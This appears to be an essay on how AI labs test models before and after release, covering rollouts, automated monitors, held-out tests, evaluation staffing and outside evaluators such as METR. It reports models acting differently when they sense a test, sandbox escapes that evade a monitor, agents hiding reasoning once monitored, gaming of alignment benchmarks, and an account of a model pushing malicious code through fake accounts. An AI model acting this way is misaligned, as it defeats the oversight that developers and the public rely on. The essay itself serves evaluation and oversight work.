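Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Researchers could help settle this disagreement by changing the newer models' belief about whether they are in a test, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described.

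### Evidence from after release

A test can only imitate the tasks, machines and circumstances of real use, and it includes far fewer of them. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations has a 5% chance of appearing in a 500-task test, but should appear about ten times in 100,000 real conversations.

Companies can collect that evidence through a staged rollout, giving a new version to their own staff or a small share of users before everyone else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues from Anthropic's experience for relying more on this approach. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before wider internal use, but long tasks on a network were hard to reproduce in a day, and the most worrying behavior emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

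The early users in a staged rollout may not resemble later ones. A company's engineers will test a coding agent thoroughly but may never ask it for medical advice. A stage that lasts a few days will also miss damage that builds up slowly, such as a growing number of errors in a customer database. Any harm falls on real people, so a rollout is a poor way to look for failures that a company can't undo.

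A company can compare two versions of a model by randomly assigning users to them over the same period. This removes much of the doubt about whether a difference in results comes from the model or from a change in the tasks. A large sample also makes the estimate more precise. With 100,000 rated conversations for each version and approval of about 90%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way, though it will be wider if many conversations come from the same people.

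Real requests seldom come with a known correct answer, so it is hard to find a measure worth comparing. Companies can count approvals, repeated requests or accepted code changes, but the GPT-4o trial shows that a model can get favorable ratings while behaving worse. People may also give a better agent harder jobs, so its success rate could stay the same even as it becomes more useful.

Reading a sample of real trajectories can show problems that a rating misses, such as an agent reaching the right result by breaking a rule. But finding rare faults takes a large sample. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 trajectories, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Automated monitors can check far more trajectories, but they also raise false alarms. At the same fault rate, if a monitor caught 90% of faulty trajectories and wrongly flagged 1% of sound ones, only about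 8% of its warnings would be correct.

Monitors also miss cases. UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treated the resulting rates as lower bounds. In another UK AISI experiment, researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that with the weakest protections, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. UK AISI tested a version of the model without safeguards, which still refused in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

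Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what matters. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. Sampled trajectories can therefore be unrepresentative, just as test results can, if the model knows that somebody may read them.

User reports need no sampling plan and can expose faults that nobody thought to test for, as they did with Claude's serving problems. But they don't give a failure rate, because most users never report anything and those who do may all be describing one widely shared example. People also can't report errors they don't notice, and they have little reason to complain about flattery. Once the team can reproduce a reported failure, it can measure how often the failure occurs, find the version in which it began, and add the request to its regression tests.

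## Why labs give evaluation to dedicated specialists

A regression test helps only if somebody runs it on every new version and finds out why a score has dropped. At a large AI company, this is a full-time job. Anthropic's 2026 job posting *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* describes engineers who build new tests and keep hundreds running on checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning. They also maintain the dashboards that researchers and managers watch, and they are on call during training runs. In one sample project, a group of tests returns strange numbers partway through a run, and the engineer must work out within hours whether the cause is the model, the harness, the data or the infrastructure. This takes reruns like those described in the section on test setups.

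### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work

Anthropic divides evaluation among several roles. In an earlier version of its *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, the engineers set standards for the whole company and work with research teams on tests for particular fields. The program manager in *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations* standardizes how teams produce results and compare them across model versions. *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* describes a separate role for testing for misuse, prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) and effects on users' well-being.

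OpenAI seems to have moved evaluation closer to training. Its 2025 job posting, *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals*, described a separate team whose tests guided decisions about training, safety and launches. By March 2026 the team was also building environments, according to *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* (2026). A later posting with the same title puts the job in Agent Post-Training, the team that trains the company's agents. The person hired will create environments for reinforcement learning, help decide what goes into major training runs, and measure whether it worked.

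A reinforcement learning environment has nearly the same parts as an agent benchmark: a task, some tools and a grader. The same people can build both, which probably helps explain the merger. But the merger also means people who supply a model's training tasks help judge the trained model.

Job postings show what companies want new staff to do, but not how those staff spend their time or whose opinion prevails when a score is disappointing. A new team description may reflect only a reorganization. No controlled study seems to have compared the two arrangements, for instance by counting how many regressions reach users under each. The case for specialists therefore rests mainly on how difficult the measurement is.

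### Skills, machines and alarms

Few people have all the skills the work needs. Anthropic requires strong programming, experience with large distributed systems and the ability to explain technical results to non-specialists. It also prefers candidates with skills in statistics, experimental design and data visualization, and practical experience with prompts and scaffolds. A researcher who excels at designing training data may have only two or three of these. The earlier posting also mentions psychometrics, the study of measuring human abilities, and even fewer engineers have that skill.

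The tests also need infrastructure that no research team would want to build for itself. Suppose a company runs 300 tests of 500 tasks each, or 150,000 attempts, on every checkpoint. If the share of attempts that crash rises from 1% to 4%, the score of a model that normally solves 65% of tasks will fall by about two points, as much as the difference between the two checkpoints in the running example. Teams that share one harness have to find and fix that fault only once. If ten teams each have their own harness, some will probably mistake the fault for a worse model.

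With that many tests, chance alone will regularly set off alarms. If a dashboard flags every drop of more than 1.96 standard errors, an unchanged model will set off 2.5% of the alarms, or seven or eight at every checkpoint. Raising the limit to three standard errors cuts this to one false alarm in every two or three checkpoints, but on a 500-task test with a standard error of 1.8 points, a drop must then exceed 5.4 points to be flagged. Keeping the lower limit and rerunning both checkpoints on the flagged tests is usually better, and would leave about one false alarm in every five checkpoints. Somebody has to set those limits and do the reruns, and Anthropic's posting includes improving the dashboards' signal-to-noise ratio.

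Delay in diagnosing a fault is expensive while the chips are running. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, Olmo 3's cluster of 1,024 chips would cost about $2,000 an hour, and a run on 50,000 chips would cost $100,000 an hour. If the model has been damaged, all the computing after that point may be wasted, but stopping the run also wastes money if the fault is only in the test harness. A researcher who last debugged the harness three months ago will take longer to tell which fault it is than someone who works on it every day.

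### Comparable numbers and people without a stake

Managers choosing between two teams' ideas need scores from the same setup, including the same output limit. Anthropic's program manager has to check which tests have scores for past models and combine the status of all tests into what the company calls a "single source of truth."

It also helps if the person running the comparison has no stake in the result. In the experiments described earlier, two runs of the same coding agent differed by two points or more about a third of the time, so a useless change will appear to gain at least two points in about one comparison out of six. A researcher who repeats the comparison up to three times and reports the best result has a 42% chance of finding such a gain. This can happen without dishonesty, because people are more likely to look for a fault in the harness when their idea does badly than when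 it does well. A specialist can set the number of runs in advance and check good results as carefully as bad ones.

### How tuning wears out a test

Even an honest comparison becomes misleading if a team uses the same tasks for every decision. Each change to the training recipe may happen to work slightly better or worse on those tasks than on similar ones. By keeping the changes that raise the score, the team gradually fits the model to the test.

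Suppose a team tries k changes, none of which makes the model better in general. Each change shifts the model's true score on the 500 test tasks by a random amount with standard deviation s, and chance in the answers adds an error with standard deviation e to each comparison. If the team keeps every change that appears to help, and the shifts add up, the expected rise in the true score on those tasks is

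rise = k × s²/√(2π(s² + e²))

The comparison of two training runs in the section on repeated tests suggests that s could be about 0.3 points and e about 1.8 points with one attempt per task. After 50 useless changes, the result would be:

| Attempts per task | Rise on the 500 test tasks (points) | Rise on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 6.0 | 0 |

More repeats make the problem worse, because the team gets better at picking changes that suit these particular tasks. Repeats also make it easier to recognize changes that really help, so they are still worth having, but a team that uses more of them needs new tasks sooner.

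A held-out test limits the damage. The specialists keep 500 other tasks that nobody on the training team can read, run them only on the few checkpoints that might become the final model, and report only the overall score. If the working test has risen by six points and the held-out test hasn't moved, the team has probably tuned its recipe to the working test. With one attempt per task, the held-out comparison has a standard error of almost two points, so the specialists would detect a false gain of six points but could easily miss one of 2.6. Each decision based on the held-out score also makes that test slightly less reliable, so the specialists should limit access to the scores as well as the questions.

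People who write training tasks shouldn't see the held-out questions, because they might unintentionally imitate them. This is harder when the same team builds the environments and the tests, as at OpenAI, because some team members can't be allowed to see what their colleagues write. Anthropic's two engineering postings and OpenAI's later one don't mention held-out tests or who may read them, so it is unclear how strictly the companies keep the tests from people who write training tasks.

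Benchmarks for alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) face the same danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game these benchmarks. A separate evaluation team could reduce this risk by keeping some of its scenarios out of training, but only if they differ enough from the known scenarios that practice on those doesn't reveal the answers.

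### The case for keeping evaluation close to training

A specialist in measurement may not know what good work looks like in finance, chemistry or law. Someone who has never valued a company can easily write a task whose answer key rewards a beginner's mistake. OpenAI has tried to solve this by hiring people with both kinds of expertise. One of its 2025 postings required a background in finance, especially investment banking or private equity, as well as strong engineering and statistical skills. This works for a few valuable fields, but a company can't hire such a person for everything its users do.

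A central team can also slow everyone down. If an experiment takes one day and the researchers then wait three days for a suitable test, they will complete 25 rounds in 100 days instead of 100. They may start using their own rough test, and nobody will then act on the results in the official dashboard. Anthropic wants candidates who have built dashboards that people "actually trust and use," which suggests that it knows some go unused.

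OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage because the people who decide what an agent should learn know which weaknesses matter and can turn a failed test directly into new training tasks. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* describes another training team, for the models behind ChatGPT, that also defines, measures and improves capabilities. For the small decisions that take up most of a researcher's week, this speed is probably worth more than independence, because a wrong decision is easy to reverse.

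Most of the disagreement disappears if different people own the platform and the tasks. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends that a dedicated team run the core infrastructure while experts in each field and product teams write most of the tasks. A lawyer can then write a contract task without knowing how to restart a crashed container, and the evaluation team can still reject a task whose reference solution fails. But a shared platform doesn't make a release test independent if the team that wrote it also wrote a training task for the same skill.

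### How independent an internal team can be

Evaluators who don't train the model still work for the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic's program manager has to make sure that published statistics are honest and accurate, and also track which results are good enough for marketing materials. The criteria for including a test cover scores on past models, comparisons with competitors and "state-of-the-art performance." If that last criterion means publishing only the tests the company's model wins, the selection can mislead even when every number is correct. For example, if two equally good models take many tests, with a standard error of three points on each score difference, a company that publishes only the tests its own model won will report an average lead of 2.4 points.

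An internal team can still stop a product. Ray reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and had described it as state-of-the-art in software engineering and several other kinds of work. OpenAI canceled the release because of the alignment results described in the first section. This is good evidence that OpenAI's evaluators can affect a major decision, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the public rarely hears about a worrying result that a company decided to overlook.

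Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The next company in the same position may have less money or a competitor closer behind it, and an internal process wouldn't force it to make the same choice.

Evaluators' independence also depends on whether they can disagree and talk to outsiders without risking their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."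 The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee who works with an outside evaluator will handle many of them. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, the remaining staff will probably tell the evaluator less if they are unsure what they may share. Written rules on what evaluation staff may share would protect both sides better than a judgment made afterwards.

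### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators don't answer to an AI company's managers, but they need its permission for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. According to Anthropic, evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong, and they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

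The most detailed result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR worked. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent just over 11 weeks on the assessment, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

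Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. The public evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

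The rest of the evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative because it said the details could speed up other developers. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and it could say where a redaction mattered. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. He may be right, but METR notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter.

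METR's access to the private report still gave the public information it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." No method described here could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the wording determines what readers conclude, so who writes the report matters most in these cases.

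METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the staff survey behind it for its small sample and question framing. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

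METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Few people can do this kind of evaluation, and the companies they evaluate are the most likely to want to hire them.

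The terms differ from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, and that it did neither. An unused veto can still influence a review, because the reviewers know about it as they write. Readers would have more reason to trust the result if the evaluator could always publish its conclusions and a second body could read the redacted evidence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Cotra objects to the current enthusiasm for auditing AI companies because the companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could prove wrong.

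### Whether AI can take over the work

Companies are already trying to automate parts of evaluation. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes a team that builds AI systems to do research and designs evaluations as part of that work. OpenAI also expects its evaluation engineers to automate what it calls "model understanding." Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

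More code doesn't mean proportionally faster progress. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff estimated on average in informal polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence and estimated the improvement of the company's models at a factor of two. An engineer who writes a new test in an afternoon may still have to wait for the next checkpoint and think about what the score means.

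The easiest tasks to hand over to an AI agent are those whose results can be checked. An agent can restart failed runs, regrade saved trajectories, search logs for cheating, and rerun an old checkpoint in a new setup. Designing a test and interpreting its results are harder to hand over, as METR's and Epoch AI's trials of models showed.

Automation also brings back the problem of independence in a new form. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faulty results. A second reviewer with the same miss rate but unrelated blind spots would leave only 1% undetected. If the second reviewer is a close copy of the first, it will miss mostly the same faults, and the undetected share could stay near 10%. A company that uses one family of models to write the training tasks, take the tests and grade the answers has this problem at every step. It can measure how often its models miss faults by having people grade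 a random sample, as Arawjo recommends for model judges. With 500 faulty results in the sample, people could estimate a 10% miss rate to within about 2.6 points, but they would first have to find those 500 without the model's help.
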